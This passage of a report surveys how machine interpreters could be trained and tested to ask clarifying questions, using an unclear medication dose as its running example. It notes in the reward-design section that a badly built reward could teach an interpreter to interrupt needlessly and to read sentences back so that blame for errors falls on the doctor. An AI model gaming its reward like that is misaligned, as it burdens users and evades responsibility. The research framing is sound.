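A machine can also give people information about a translation and let them judge it for themselves. Most research on this has used written chat, where people have time to look at a mark on the text.

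*Same translation but different experience* (2013) reports a laboratory experiment on machine-translated conversations in which some messages had their keywords highlighted. The researchers expected the highlighting to help readers overlook translation errors and focus on what the writer meant. An uncertainty flag has the opposite purpose, which is to draw attention to possible errors. If an interpreter highlighted "quince" because the dose is important, the patient would pay more attention to the number without being warned that it might be wrong.

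*Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation* describes other aids for translated messages, such as a second translation beside the first, an automatic back-translation or a label for the writer's mood. It reports that in experiments, aids like these have made messages clearer and easier to understand. That helps in a chat between colleagues, but a clinic also needs to know whether people reject the wrong translations and accept the right ones, because a message can become easier to understand and still be false.

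A second translation comes closest to showing doubt. If the two versions differ in meaning, the reader can see that there was a choice and ask about it. But like other checks that start from the transcript, a second translation would miss the blurred dose.

BBN's researchers had studied similar aids for speech translation before they turned to questions. *Evaluating different confirmation strategies for speech to speech translation systems* (Stallard, Prasad and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes methods that automatically filter out likely mistranslations from methods that ask the speaker to approve something, such as the words the machine recognized or a back-translation of what it is about to say.

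Reading back the words the system heard can expose a misheard dose, and translating its output back into the original language can expose a wrong translation like the Kansas trooper's. A filter doesn't require anyone's attention, but if it blocks a sentence, someone still has to repeat it.

Two years later, Prasad and colleagues criticised the approval methods for putting the whole burden on the speaker, who has to notice the error, work out its cause and find another way to say the sentence. People do not always notice the error. When Skantze's city guide repeated misheard words back to its users, they left most of them uncorrected. A doctor with a patient waiting may also glance at a warning and carry on. The AskQE test could not show this because it had no users. A back-translation may also reassure a speaker without improving the translation.

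BBN's spoken questions avoided part of this problem because they held up the translation until the speaker responded. They also went to the person who knew the answer, before the listener had heard anything wrong. Colouring doubtful words on the patient's screen doesn't hold up the translation or put a question to the speaker, but it adds no turns and can be done for every doubtful word. None of these experiments compared the two methods in the same live conversation.

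## How could a machine interpreter be trained to interrupt well?

Engineers decided by hand what Verbmobil and BBN's interpreter should ask about. A developer today can start from a general model and shape its interruptions in four ways: give it written instructions, have it imitate recorded interpreters, train it on pairs of better and worse continuations, or let it practise in simulated conversations and score the outcome. Nearly all the evidence comes from systems that work in one language. It is more useful for showing how each method goes wrong than for predicting how often a trained interpreter would get a medication dose right.

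### Written instructions

The easiest method is to give the model a written rule, such as "If you are unsure of a number, ask the doctor before you translate it." This requires no training data, but because the model itself doesn't change, the developer can only rewrite the rule and test again if the model follows it badly.

Models often follow such rules badly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a small open model questions about financial tables. Some were ambiguous, such as a request for a figure that didn't specify which of two years. When told to ask first, the model asked for clarification on every question, clear or not. When allowed to choose, it asked about 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones.

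Telling a model the cost of a question may not help it decide when to ask. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, had six open models work out why a simulated robot had failed. The models could act on their own diagnosis or ask a person, at a stated cost. Changing that cost fourfold did not change how often they asked. In a related test, the models could answer that the cause "cannot be determined". In three of the six combinations of model and failure type the researchers examined, moving this option from last to first in the list cut its use from at least 78 percent to at most 6 percent.

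These models were fairly small, and a leading one would probably follow instructions better. But the experiment also suggests a safer design. Four of the six models diagnosed failures better when they received the robot's force readings as text. An interpreting model likewise needs the recogniser's alternatives and their probabilities, not just the word "fifteen". Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties, not on the model's confidence. A separate program could make that decision, and the model would only word the question.

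### Imitating interpreters

A model can learn to imitate human interpreters from recordings in which every rendition, question and correction is marked. Training raises the probability the model gives to what the interpreter did next. Sperber and colleagues suggest that systems could learn to imitate how interpreters prevent and recover from errors, but they warn against copying interpreters uncritically. The recordings would include questions like those of the hospital interpreter who took over the doctor's interview, and requests to pause that a machine wouldn't need because they arise from the limits of human memory.

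A more basic problem is that people and machines are unsure about different things. An interpreter in the room may hear "fifty" clearly when the speech recogniser does not, so the recording contains no question at the point where the machine should ask one.

Interruptions are also rare, so a model can match most of a recording without learning to interrupt. Li and colleagues trained their model on about 1,300 example conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification. The model's answers improved, but it never asked a question in the test.

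*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reports much more success with imitation, in a game where a shop assistant has to work out which item a customer means. A program that knew the right item supplied the best move at every step, and the model that imitated it asked the right number of questions in 98 percent of test cases. But the model also received a list of the possible items, and in clear cases the list contained only one, so it could tell from the list whether to ask. An interpreter couldn't be given such a list, because nobody can list everything a patient might have meant. The researchers had also added 18,600 artificial examples, because only 162 of the 11,082 real ones needed exactly three questions.

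Imitation also treats all mistakes alike. Asking a pointless question about a hotel counts as much against the model as failing to ask about a dose. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that the model's choices therefore don't change with how burdensome a question is. So a court and a clinic would each need their own recordings.

### Judging a question by what it leads to

In preference training, each example contains two possible continuations of the same conversation and a label showing which is better. Training makes the preferred continuation more likely relative to the other. The result depends on who chooses the labels and how much of the conversation they see.

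Language models rarely ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect this is because raters usually compare only the next turn, where a complete answer built on a guess looks better than a question.

With an interpreter, the bias would be worse. Suppose raters who speak only Spanish compare two versions of the visit with the unclear dose. In one, they hear "quince miligramos" straight away. In the other, the machine says it is checking the number with the doctor, and they have to wait. If the doctor meant fifty, the question prevented a serious error, but these raters notice only the delay.

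If a machine asks 20 questions and 7 of them prevent a wrong dose, raters who don't speak both languages will notice the interruptions but not the errors they prevented. Training on their ratings would teach the machine to ask fewer questions, including useful ones. Bilingual raters would do better, but they would also need to know what the machine would have said if it hadn't asked.

Zhang and colleagues let the conversation continue before choosing the better response. They used factual questions that have different answers depending on what the person meant, such as questions about "football". Their method has six steps:

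1. Treat each acceptable answer to a question as belonging to a different user.
2. Generate six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a simulator write each user's reply to each clarifying question.
4. Have a model answer the original question again, using each reply.
5. Score every clarifying question, and the direct answer, by the share of users who get the answer they wanted. If there is a tie, prefer the direct answer.
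6. Turn the ranking into pairs and train on them.

The researchers first tested models that always ask one question. The model built on Llama 3 scored 31.5 out of 100 for correct answers before preference training. Training on ordinary single-turn ratings lowered the score slightly, to 30.9, while training on later outcomes raised it to 36.5. With two other starting models, single-turn ratings helped a little and later outcomes helped more.

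The method mainly taught the model to ask better questions and was less successful at teaching it when to ask. A version that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so for 56 percent of the questions. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices at the same rate. Those judgements are an imperfect standard for when to ask, since asking doesn't help if the model can't use the reply.

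Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each possible response by simulating further ahead in the conversation. A language model plays a user with a hidden goal, and the conversation continues for up to three more turns. The researchers rate each simulated continuation for task success and interactivity, subtract a penalty for the amount of text, and average the results. They use these scores to choose training pairs, or as rewards.

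In one example, a user asked for a short program without giving the details. A complete program full of guesses was rated higher for immediate helpfulness, but a response that asked about the details first was rated higher over the longer term and led to a program that passed every test.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and finished 10.4 percent faster than those who used the original. They were also 15.6 percent faster than people who used the original model with instructions to ask questions. One user complained that the instructed version "asked me the same questions over and over."

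An interpreter would need longer simulations than these. A wrong dose may go unnoticed for the next three turns, or for the whole conversation, so the simulation should continue until the patient has to state how much medicine to take.

### Rewards that teach too few questions or too many

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try the same situation several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

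A reward for correct answers alone may not be enough to teach a model to ask. When Li and colleagues trained a model this way, it asked for clarification on only 8.7 percent of the ambiguous questions. It had started from a version that never asked, so it had few examples of asking to learn from. They used groups of five attempts. If a model asks 2 percent of the time, about 90 percent of such groups contain no request for clarification, and the model cannot learn from those groups whether asking helps.

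Li and colleagues therefore added two rewards. The first gives 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, and takes away 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The second measures how useful the reply was:

Gain = ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without it)

Suppose the doctor meant fifty, and the reply raises the probability of "fifty" from 0.42 to 0.98. The gain is 0.85, which the researchers multiply by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.25 points. A question that adds no information scores nothing. The researchers calculate these probabilities with a fixed copy of the model, because results were much worse when they used the model being trained.

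With both rewards, the model asked for clarification on 87 percent of the ambiguous questions, and its answers improved from 0.683 to 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also asked for clarification on 26 percent of the clear ones. Only 16 percent of the questions in this data set are ambiguous, so most of the model's interruptions would be unnecessary. Out of every 100 questions, it would interrupt on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones.

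CollabLLM has the same weakness. On a set of questions unlike its training data, it asked for clarification on about 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o, and on about 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 4 percent. Wu and colleagues report that it had the best average accuracy, but that average gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight, and clear questions are far more common in most conversations.

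A badly designed reward could train a machine interpreter to interrupt far too often. If the interpreter loses points for wrong translations but not for questions, asking is almost always the safer choice. It could read every sentence back to the doctor, and the doctor's "yes" would shift the blame for any remaining error to the doctor. Raters who want a medical machine to look careful might also reward this behavior. To prevent it, the reward has to penalize every question, even sensible ones, and count any error that remains after a read-back as the interpreter's.

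In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shop game, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question deducts 0.1. If the reply always revealed the correct answer, asking would raise the expected score whenever the chance of a wrong answer was above 5 percent. Even so, in one of five GRPO training runs, the model stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed more. GRPO gives every move in a game the same credit, whether a question was useful or redundant.

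The researchers' own method freezes the language model, which writes one possible question and one possible answer. Reinforcement learning trains only a small add-on that chooses which to use. All five runs earned an average of 0.94 points, about the same as imitation. The frozen model had already learned from the program that knew the right item, so the result doesn't show that a system could learn everything from outcomes. But the design suits interpreting, because training the add-on cannot damage the translations.

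### A simulated clinic

The procedure below is a sketch, not a published system. It extends the shop game to two speakers, two languages and sound.

1. **Private goals.** One language model plays an English-speaking doctor, who has to prescribe fifty milligrams every evening. Another plays a Spanish-speaking patient, who has to find out how much to take and mention an allergy. Neither sees the other's instructions.
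2. **Planned trouble.** A speech synthesiser reads their lines aloud. A program covers the end of "fifty" with noise, or has the doctor say something ambiguous, and records the place and the true meaning. It also adds noise to unimportant words and leaves some conversations undisturbed.
3. **The choice.** After each turn, the interpreter translates, uses more general wording, adds a flag or asks a question. If it asks, the speaker replies, but not always helpfully. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, the person gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, an unhelpful one 15 percent and a wrong one 5 percent.
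4. **The outcome.** At the end, the patient states what medicine to take and the doctor states what the patient reported. The program compares both with the private goals.
5. **The reward.** The interpreter receives a score for task success, minus a charge for each interruption.
6. **The comparison.** The program returns to the moment of doubt and plays out each possible choice several times, so that the interpreter learns what that one choice changed.

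Suppose a conversation starts at 100 points and, as in the earlier example, loses 100 for a wrong dose, 5 for a mistake in small talk and 3 for an interruption. The interpreter then scores higher on average if it asks about the unclear dose and doesn't interrupt the small talk.

The scoring needs no special rule for generalising or flagging, apart from a small penalty if they slow the conversation down. A general phrase such as "the prescribed amount" scores well only if the patient still ends up knowing the dose.

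The program has to repeat each situation, because a guess can be right by luck. An interpreter that says "fifteen" without asking will sometimes earn the full 100 points. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) deals with this problem for groups of language models by first finding sequences of actions that reliably earn good rewards, then choosing individual training examples.

A developer could also train the interpreter to state its confidence, for example by having it give a probability that its translation is right and subtracting the Brier score from its reward. If "fifteen" has a 55 percent chance of being right, stating 0.55 lowers the reward by 0.25 on average and stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.37, so the interpreter earns more reward by stating its confidence accurately than by overstating it.

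The main danger is that the interpreter learns features of the simulation that don't carry over to the clinic. In Pathak and Krishna's work, one image classifier identified the cause of a robot's failure with 99.8 percent accuracy, but this fell to 60.5 percent with new camera angles. One cause involved moving a container, and the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture. An interpreter could similarly learn to recognise the simulation's artificial noise. The developer should reserve some kinds of noise and ambiguity for testing.

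The simulated people matter just as much. Li and colleagues used a cooperative simulator with full information about what the user meant, and they acknowledge that real replies may be harder to use. A language model playing a patient may also recognize and question a wrong dose of medicine. The interpreter would then learn that staying silent is safe, because the simulated patient catches errors that most real patients would miss.

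### Models that listen while they speak

A full-duplex speech model listens and speaks at the same time. Moshi, an open model that many researchers use, updates its output every 80 milliseconds. An interpreter with this ability could stop in the middle of "quince" (fifteen) when the doctor says "sorry, fifty", but carry on when the patient only murmurs "mm-hm".

Training a model to tell a real interruption from a murmur such as "uh-huh" is difficult. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, found that GRPO often changed how readily a model stopped speaking without changing how well it recognised a real interruption. Before training, BayLing-Duplex stopped for 76 percent of interruptions and 80 percent of murmurs. After GRPO, it stopped for about 5 percent of each, so it made fewer false stops only because it rarely stopped at all.

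Hu and colleagues' alternative uses the model's probabilities of stopping. If these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at three successive moments, the chance that it stops at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. Training directly raises that figure for interruptions and lowers it for murmurs, so the model can learn even from situations that it always gets wrong. After this training, BayLing-Duplex stopped for 96 percent of interruptions and 22 percent of murmurs. The comparison may be unfair to GRPO, which had only one run per model and used settings chosen for the other method. Training could also remove an interpreter's useful questions along with the needless ones, as it did with BayLing's stops.

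Rewarding a model for its timing can also damage what it says. *ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on timing made speech models highly repetitive. To avoid this, it trains the decision to speak separately from the choice of words. *HiPLEX* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) does the same and adds a separate reward for the quality of the response. If a reply comes late, its training is designed to discourage the waiting that came before, not the reply itself.

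Most of this work teaches models the normal timing of conversation. An interpreter also has to speak up because of what someone said, and full-duplex models are poor at that. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) played spoken monologues to several models and changed one sentence at a time. PersonaPlex, a model related to Moshi, started speaking after 83 percent of 1.5-second silences, 34 percent of direct questions and 10 percent of neutral sentences, but only 7 percent of false claims.

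The speaker then asked the models to interrupt straight away if anything was wrong. PersonaPlex spoke up after 10 percent of false claims and 9 percent of neutral sentences. Even when the speaker stopped talking for ten seconds, only about 15 percent of PersonaPlex's replies to false claims challenged them, and 7 percent of its replies to dangerous plans gave a warning.

Commercial models have related problems. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1, on eight conversational actions, one of which was interrupting to help. The models performed unevenly, often did not follow an action through sensibly, and adapted little to different settings.

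A developer building an interpreter on one of these models would still have to teach it that an unclear dose is a reason to speak. The recogniser's alternative transcriptions could show that a dose is unclear, if the developer connects them to the part of the system that decides when to talk.

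## How would one test whether it interrupts well?

A developer who has trained an interpreter to ask about unclear doses still has to test whether its questions help. The usual translation scores can't measure this, because they count a good question as an error.

### Why translation scores penalise a good question

The most widely used score, BLEU, compares a system's output with a reference translation that a person wrote beforehand. It breaks the output into short chunks of words and checks how many also occur in the reference (Downie and Moorkens, 2026, *What do the metrics mean?*).

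Suppose a doctor prescribes fifty milligrams every evening before bed, and the reference translation is "Tome cincuenta miligramos cada noche antes de acostarse". One machine guesses and says "quince" (fifteen) instead of "cincuenta" (fifty), so seven of its eight words, or 88 percent, match the reference. A second machine tells the patient "Estoy confirmando la dosis con el doctor" (I am checking the dose with the doctor), asks the doctor, and then gives the correct sentence. Only 8 of its 15 words to the patient, or 53 percent, match. The machine that gave the wrong dose therefore scores higher, and it still does when the score compares longer sequences of words.

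Newer scores don't depend on matching words, and some need no reference translation, but they still rate how well the output reflects what the speaker said, which doesn't include the interpreter's own remarks, such as "I am checking the dose". Many tests also use recordings, and a recorded doctor can't answer a question, so asking one can only lower the score.

Sperber and colleagues warn that much of what interpreters do well may lower scores based on similarity to a reference translation. They cite a 2024 study in which speech translation beat human interpreters on such scores, although users tend to find the machine's output worse in practice. Fantinuoli calls this an "accuracy illusion" and describes a business meeting in which the system gets the names and figures right but lags two turns behind. The participants interrupt each other, go back over what they said and finally switch to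 English.

Having people count errors doesn't solve the problem by itself. Downie and Moorkens compare two studies of church interpreters who added linking words that the preacher had not used. In one study, the researcher thought the additions helped the congregation follow, while the other study counted similar additions as errors. Downie and Moorkens conclude that a test should first measure how far the interpreting achieved its purpose in the situation where people used it.

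### Six measures

Fantinuoli suggests counting repairs, among other things. That is useful for finding trouble, but a high count could mean that the machine causes many problems or that it is good at fixing them. Separate measures avoid this confusion:

- **Catch rate:** of the renditions that would have done harm, the share that the machine interrupted about before passing them on.
- **Need rate:** of all the interruptions, the share that concerned such a rendition.
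- **Fix rate:** of the needed interruptions, the share after which the listener got the right meaning.
- **Added time:** how much longer the conversation took than it would have without interruptions.
- **Understanding:** what each person believes was said and agreed, checked separately.
- **Task success:** whether the people achieved what they came for, such as the patient taking the right dose.

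To calculate the first two, the machine has to save the rendition it would have given if it had not asked. Bilingual reviewers can then judge whether that rendition would have done harm.

The table shows invented counts for three systems that each interpret the same 20 clinic visits. The visits have 1,000 turns, and without questions each system would make 40 harmful errors. Each interruption takes ten seconds.

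| Invented example | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 400 | 20 | 60 |
| Harmful errors it asked about | 38 | 16 | 32 |
| Harmful errors it fixed | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| Correct renditions its questions spoiled | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Catch rate** | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| **Need rate** | 10% | 80% | 53% |
| **Fix rate** | 79% | 94% | 38% |
| **Harmful errors left** | 14 | 25 | 29 |
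| **Added time per visit** | 200 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |

System C has a good catch rate and a fair need rate, but it leaves the most errors. Perhaps it can only say "Please repeat that" and keeps getting the same unclear word. System B asks only when an error is almost certain, so it has the best need and fix rates but misses most of the errors. System A leaves the fewest errors but interrupts 20 times per visit.

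The choice between A and B depends on how much harm an interruption does. With the earlier values of 100 units for an uncaught error and 3 for an interruption, the total harm is 2,600 units for A, 2,560 for B, and 4,000 for a machine that never asks. A is clearly better if an interruption counts as 2 units, and B is clearly better if it counts as 4.

A low need rate isn't always a fault, because asking about a dose, for example, can be worthwhile even when an error is unlikely. The need rate is more useful for comparing systems that ask about equally often.

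To check understanding, a bilingual examiner should ask the patient, in Spanish and in private, how much medicine to take and when. The examiner should also ask the doctor what the patient reported and agreed to. The machine should not translate these interviews, since it could repeat or hide its own mistakes.

Asking people what they liked is a poor test of whether an interpreter interrupts well. Sperber and colleagues mention a 1994 study in which users of human interpreters said they had no particular preference for natural intonation, although it improved their scores on comprehension tests. Questions about interpreters in general are especially unreliable. Downie and Moorkens describe a study in which users preferred an uninvolved interpreter in general, but wanted the interpreter at their own event to explain unfamiliar terms and clear up misunderstandings. Evaluators should therefore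 ask users about a particular interruption, preferably while playing it back.

### Comparing policies on a curve

The table above compares each system at a single setting. A developer could make B ask more often by lowering the chance of error at which it interrupts, so B's low catch rate may only reflect a high threshold. A risk-coverage curve shows the whole range of settings. For each one, it plots the share of utterances the system translates without asking (coverage) and the share of those translations that contain a harmful error (risk).

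At 100 percent coverage, all three systems have a risk of 4 percent. System B asks a question on 20 of the 1,000 turns, which leaves 24 harmful errors among the other 980, so its coverage is 98 percent and its risk is 2.4 percent. System C has 94 percent coverage and 0.9 percent risk. To compare them fairly, the developer changes B's setting until it asks on 60 turns, as C does. If B then catches 30 of the 40 errors, its risk is 10 in 940, or 1.1 percent. C would be slightly better than B at finding errors, although its questions are much worse.

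The curve also needs a baseline. A machine that chose turns to ask about at random would have a risk of about 4 percent at any coverage, so a detector is useful only if its curve falls below that line. Researchers sometimes summarize the curve by the area under it. For an interpreter, this gives weight to settings nobody would use, such as asking about half of all turns. Comparing systems at the few settings a clinic would accept makes more sense.

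On a risk-coverage curve, a turn counts as safe once the machine has asked about it, which is why C looks good. A second curve can correct this by plotting the harmful errors left at the end of the visit against the number of interruptions. Measuring those errors requires live conversations or simulated people who answer, because the errors depend on what happens after the question.

### What existing benchmarks measure

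None of the following benchmarks scores a machine for interrupting two people while it interprets for them. Each covers part of the job.

Several benchmarks test whether a model asks its user for missing information. *When and What to Ask* (2026) presents AskBench, which turns ordinary question-and-answer tests into conversations with checkpoints so a judge can score the model's questions and its final answer. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long computer tasks and lets the model ask a simulated user for it. In runs where the model asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for too much 38 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little 31 percent of the time. The most common fault was combining several questions into one. An interpreter should avoid this too, because a doctor who answers "yes" to a two-part question may be answering only half of it.

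*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models 100 times each on office tasks from LHAW. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models may behave differently. Every task lacked some information, so the experiment could show that a model fails to ask but not that it asks needlessly.

Other benchmarks test the timing of speech. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, which checks whether a voice model stays quiet during a pause, answers when the user has finished and responds when the user interrupts it. Models now do very well at responding to interruptions. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) reports that its model responded to every interruption and that its answers scored 3.96 out of 5 for quality. But a model that responds to every interruption can still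 have other faults. *D2* (2026) lists results for BayLing-Duplex, which also responded every time but took about five seconds to do so and wrongly started talking in about 28 percent of pauses.

*TurnBench* (2026) tests whether 14 systems can tell from a two-person conversation when one speaker has finished or is interrupting the other. The best system detected 84.5 percent of finished turns and 94.5 percent of interruptions. False alarms about interruptions were most common in casual conversation, where people often murmur "mm-hm". An interpreter needs this ability to find a good moment for its question, but TurnBench doesn't test whether the question is worth asking.

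Only one of these timing tests, a later version of Full-Duplex-Bench, includes a third party. Somebody else talks to the user while the model is speaking, and the test records whether the model treats those words as addressed to it. An interpreter in a clinic would have to handle a similar situation when a nurse walks in with a question for the doctor. But the model in this test is one of the two parties to the conversation, whereas an interpreter is a third party helping two other people talk.

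Tests of ambiguous or live translation, such as those by Züfle and colleagues and by Macháček and colleagues, mostly measure whether a system notices a problem, and models did poorly on both. Other tests compare output quality, as *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) does for human and machine simultaneous interpreting between English and Chinese. NIST's test sentences for SRI's system are older and cover only one direction, but they are still a good model because they include the question, the speaker's answer and the final translation.

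*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) is the closest match in form. Two simulated users write in different languages and see only the translated messages that an interpreter program passes between them. A language model judges the result against a checklist of yes-or-no questions about meaning, purpose and tone, and social matters such as politeness. The researchers built 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean.

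In six-turn conversations, interpreters based on two fast commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash, met 92 to 94 percent of the requirements for individual turns. Two weaker systems met 45 to 47 percent. All did slightly worse on requirements for the whole conversation, such as consistency and whether the users reached their goal.

Haznitrama and Oh also found that a standard quality score often missed failures. Google Translate's translation of a line about being unable to change the past scored in the top quarter but met only 2 of 23 requirements, partly because it sounded cold.

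The benchmark uses text and leaves out delays, tone of voice and turn-taking, so it can't measure how much an interruption disrupts a conversation. A developer could extend it by hiding an ambiguity in a message, letting the interpreter ask about it, and checking what both users believe at the end. The conversations would have to be live because a fixed script contains no answer to an unexpected question, although Haznitrama and Oh found that replaying one gives similar scores for much less money.

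The developer would also have to check the judge. One candidate, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was right 96.6 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 38.6 percent when the researchers reworded the requirements so that the correct answer changed from yes to no. The judge they chose, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human annotators 75.4 percent of the time, though the annotators could not read the original language. That may be enough to compare prototypes, but the developer would have to test with real people before claiming that patients understood their doses.

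### An experiment with people

NIST's live test of BBN's interpreter included few risky details, no screen warnings and no human interpreter. The design proposed below is meant to fill those gaps.

In each pair, two volunteers with no common language play a doctor and a patient. They do four tasks of similar difficulty, such as discussing a prescription or planning care after an operation. Each task contains six planted problems. Three could do harm, such as noise over the end of "fifty" or the sentence "You should be walking by Friday". The other three are trivial, such as an unclear street name. The doctor reads the key lines from a card and otherwise speaks freely, with the usual hesitations.

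Every pair goes through all four conditions, in varying order and with a different task each time:

1. **Silent:** the machine gives its best guess and privately records where it would have asked.
2. **Screen flag:** the machine gives its best guess and marks the doubtful word on both people's screens, each in their own language, with the alternative beside it.
3. **Spoken question:** the machine asks the speaker before it translates, and tells the other person what it is doing.
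4. **Human interpreter:** a professional works over a video link and decides freely when to interrupt.

The three machine conditions use the same translation model and the same uncertainty threshold, so any difference between them comes from what the machine does when that threshold is reached. The human interpreter hears the same noisy audio that the machine receives, so that differences in sound quality don't affect the comparison.

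Afterwards, bilingual examiners interview the two people separately, and the patient lays out the next day's dose with dummy tablets. Reviewers score the answers without knowing which condition the pair was in.

BBN's test had only nine pairs, and this experiment would need many more. Suppose 30 percent of the harmful problems lead to a wrong belief in the silent condition and 15 percent do so with spoken questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 120 harmful problems per condition. With three per task, that means 40 pairs, or somewhat more because problems in the same conversation are not independent. If 20 percent led to a wrong belief with screen flags, showing that spoken questions are better than flags would take about 900 problems per condition, or 300 pairs.

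If spoken questions prevented many harmful misunderstandings and added only a minute or so, a machine interpreter should interrupt about details like these. If screen flags worked equally well, they would be better because they hold up the conversation less. Video recordings could show whether the flags failed when nobody was looking at the screen.

Questions might also make no difference, and the records from the silent condition would help explain why. If the machine rarely recorded a doubt about the planted problems, it needs a better detector. If it recorded doubts but the pairs resolved the problems themselves, the questions were unnecessary. If the machine asked and the patient still got the dose wrong, the wording of the question or the handling of the answer is at fault.

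The researchers should also plant a few errors that the machine is unlikely to detect, such as a false friend. If people noticed fewer of these when the machine asked about other things, its questions would have made them too trusting when it was silent. In that case, the machine could prevent some errors without making patients safer overall.

Comparing the machine with the human interpreters would show how much it could improve. If they asked less often than the machine and left fewer misunderstandings, the machine should learn to use context better before it asks more questions. If they missed most of the same problems, those problems may be too hard to hear.

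The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a language that machines translate badly, such as Burmese, because a result for English and Spanish might not hold there. Volunteers with dummy tablets also can't show how a frightened patient reacts to an interruption.

### What the SAFE AI toolkit asks of buyers and vendors

Hospitals and courts are choosing products without such evidence. The SAFE AI Task Force, an American group that represents parts of the interpreting industry, has published five checklists for them with the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology. The checklists are in Part A of their *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, described in an announcement (SAFE AI Task Force, 2025).

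The first covers whether the buyer's organisation is ready, for example in its privacy rules, staff training and quality checks. The second addresses the particular needs of healthcare, law, education and business. Buyers use the third to rate the risk of each intended use and decide when to hand over to a human interpreter. The fourth assesses vendors in ten areas, including technical fitness, security, support and the handover to a human. The fifth supplies wording for calls for tender and makes a pilot and human backup mandatory.

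The risk scale in Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* has five points, from no risk to high risk. By design, each organisation decides what counts as low or high. This is reasonable because the setting alone doesn't determine the danger. In Localization Today's *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* (2026), one of four interviewees involved in the project gives the example of a restaurant order, which seems harmless but could be dangerous if the customer has a peanut allergy. However, two hospitals could give the same use different ratings and both follow the toolkit correctly.

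In the same interview, Molly Glass, a deaf interpreter, says that AI interpreting tools should have ways to repair errors as they happen, and that platforms should collect the tools' error rates and share them with users. A machine that asks about an unclear dose would do the first, and a vendor could do the second by reporting the catch, need and fix rates separately for each language.

Part B is to cover technical specifications and should include more about such figures. The task force has announced that Part B will set out user controls, basic expectations of the models and performance measures. In the interview, the panel promises it for "the fall", but the year is unclear because the interview was published in March 2026 and seems to have been recorded earlier. Slator reported that Parts B and C had not come out, and MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework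 for Automated Interpreting*, a notice about an April 2026 meeting, mentions only Part A. Part B does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

A hospital can still collect the figures itself during the pilot that Part A requires. It could have a professional interpreter listen in, correct any dangerous error on the spot, and note each time the machine asked a question or should have asked one.

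## Is it the machine's place to interrupt, and who should decide?

A hospital can run a pilot to measure how many errors a machine's questions prevent, but that won't settle whether a machine should add words of its own to other people's conversations. On one view, an interpreter only carries words from one language into another. On the other, an interpreter takes part in every conversation it translates, even if it adds nothing of its own.

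### Channel or participant?

Under the channel view, the doctor and the patient remain responsible for what they say. CEPEJ adopts a version of this view for courts, where interpreters do not advise anyone, explain legal consequences or mediate. The hospital interpreter who told a doctor "I'm sure she does" instead of translating the question had stepped outside this role. A machine that only translates can't answer for the patient, and it is easier to check, because every sentence it speaks should match one that somebody said.

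One argument against the channel view is that translation forces the interpreter to make choices. Spanish words for "cousin" specify the cousin's sex, and the machine has to translate the blurred dose as some number or leave it out. A machine that picks "quince" affects the patient's treatment more than one that asks. Fantinuoli therefore wants machine interpreters to become "adaptive" participants instead of passive conduits.

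For the dose, both views lead to the same answer. On a bad telephone line, the listener hears the crackle and knows when to ask. A machine interpreter can sound clear even when its translation is wrong. A faithful channel would also convey the doubt, and a machine can do that only by asking a question or flagging the uncertainty.

The views do conflict when the machine has fully understood the speaker but could still add something. Fantinuoli lists "surface potential harms" among the behaviours for future systems. If that meant warning a patient that two medicines don't mix, the machine would be giving medical advice that neither the doctor nor the patient asked for. Fantinuoli also recommends the "least-invasive choices" when the stakes are high. This makes more sense as advice to interfere as little as possible with what the speaker meant than as a reason to guess quietly, because a five-second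 question interferes less with the meaning than getting a number wrong.

### Can a machine interpret at all?

The interpreting scholar Franz Pöchhacker doubts that machines interpret at all. Sperber and colleagues summarise his argument as that interpreting requires immediacy, embodiment and agency, and they find that current systems meet only the immediacy requirement. Embodiment includes being present where people are talking, and using gestures, faces and objects as well as words. Pöchhacker associates agency with intentions, and so with being human, but accepts that a machine might have some degree of it.

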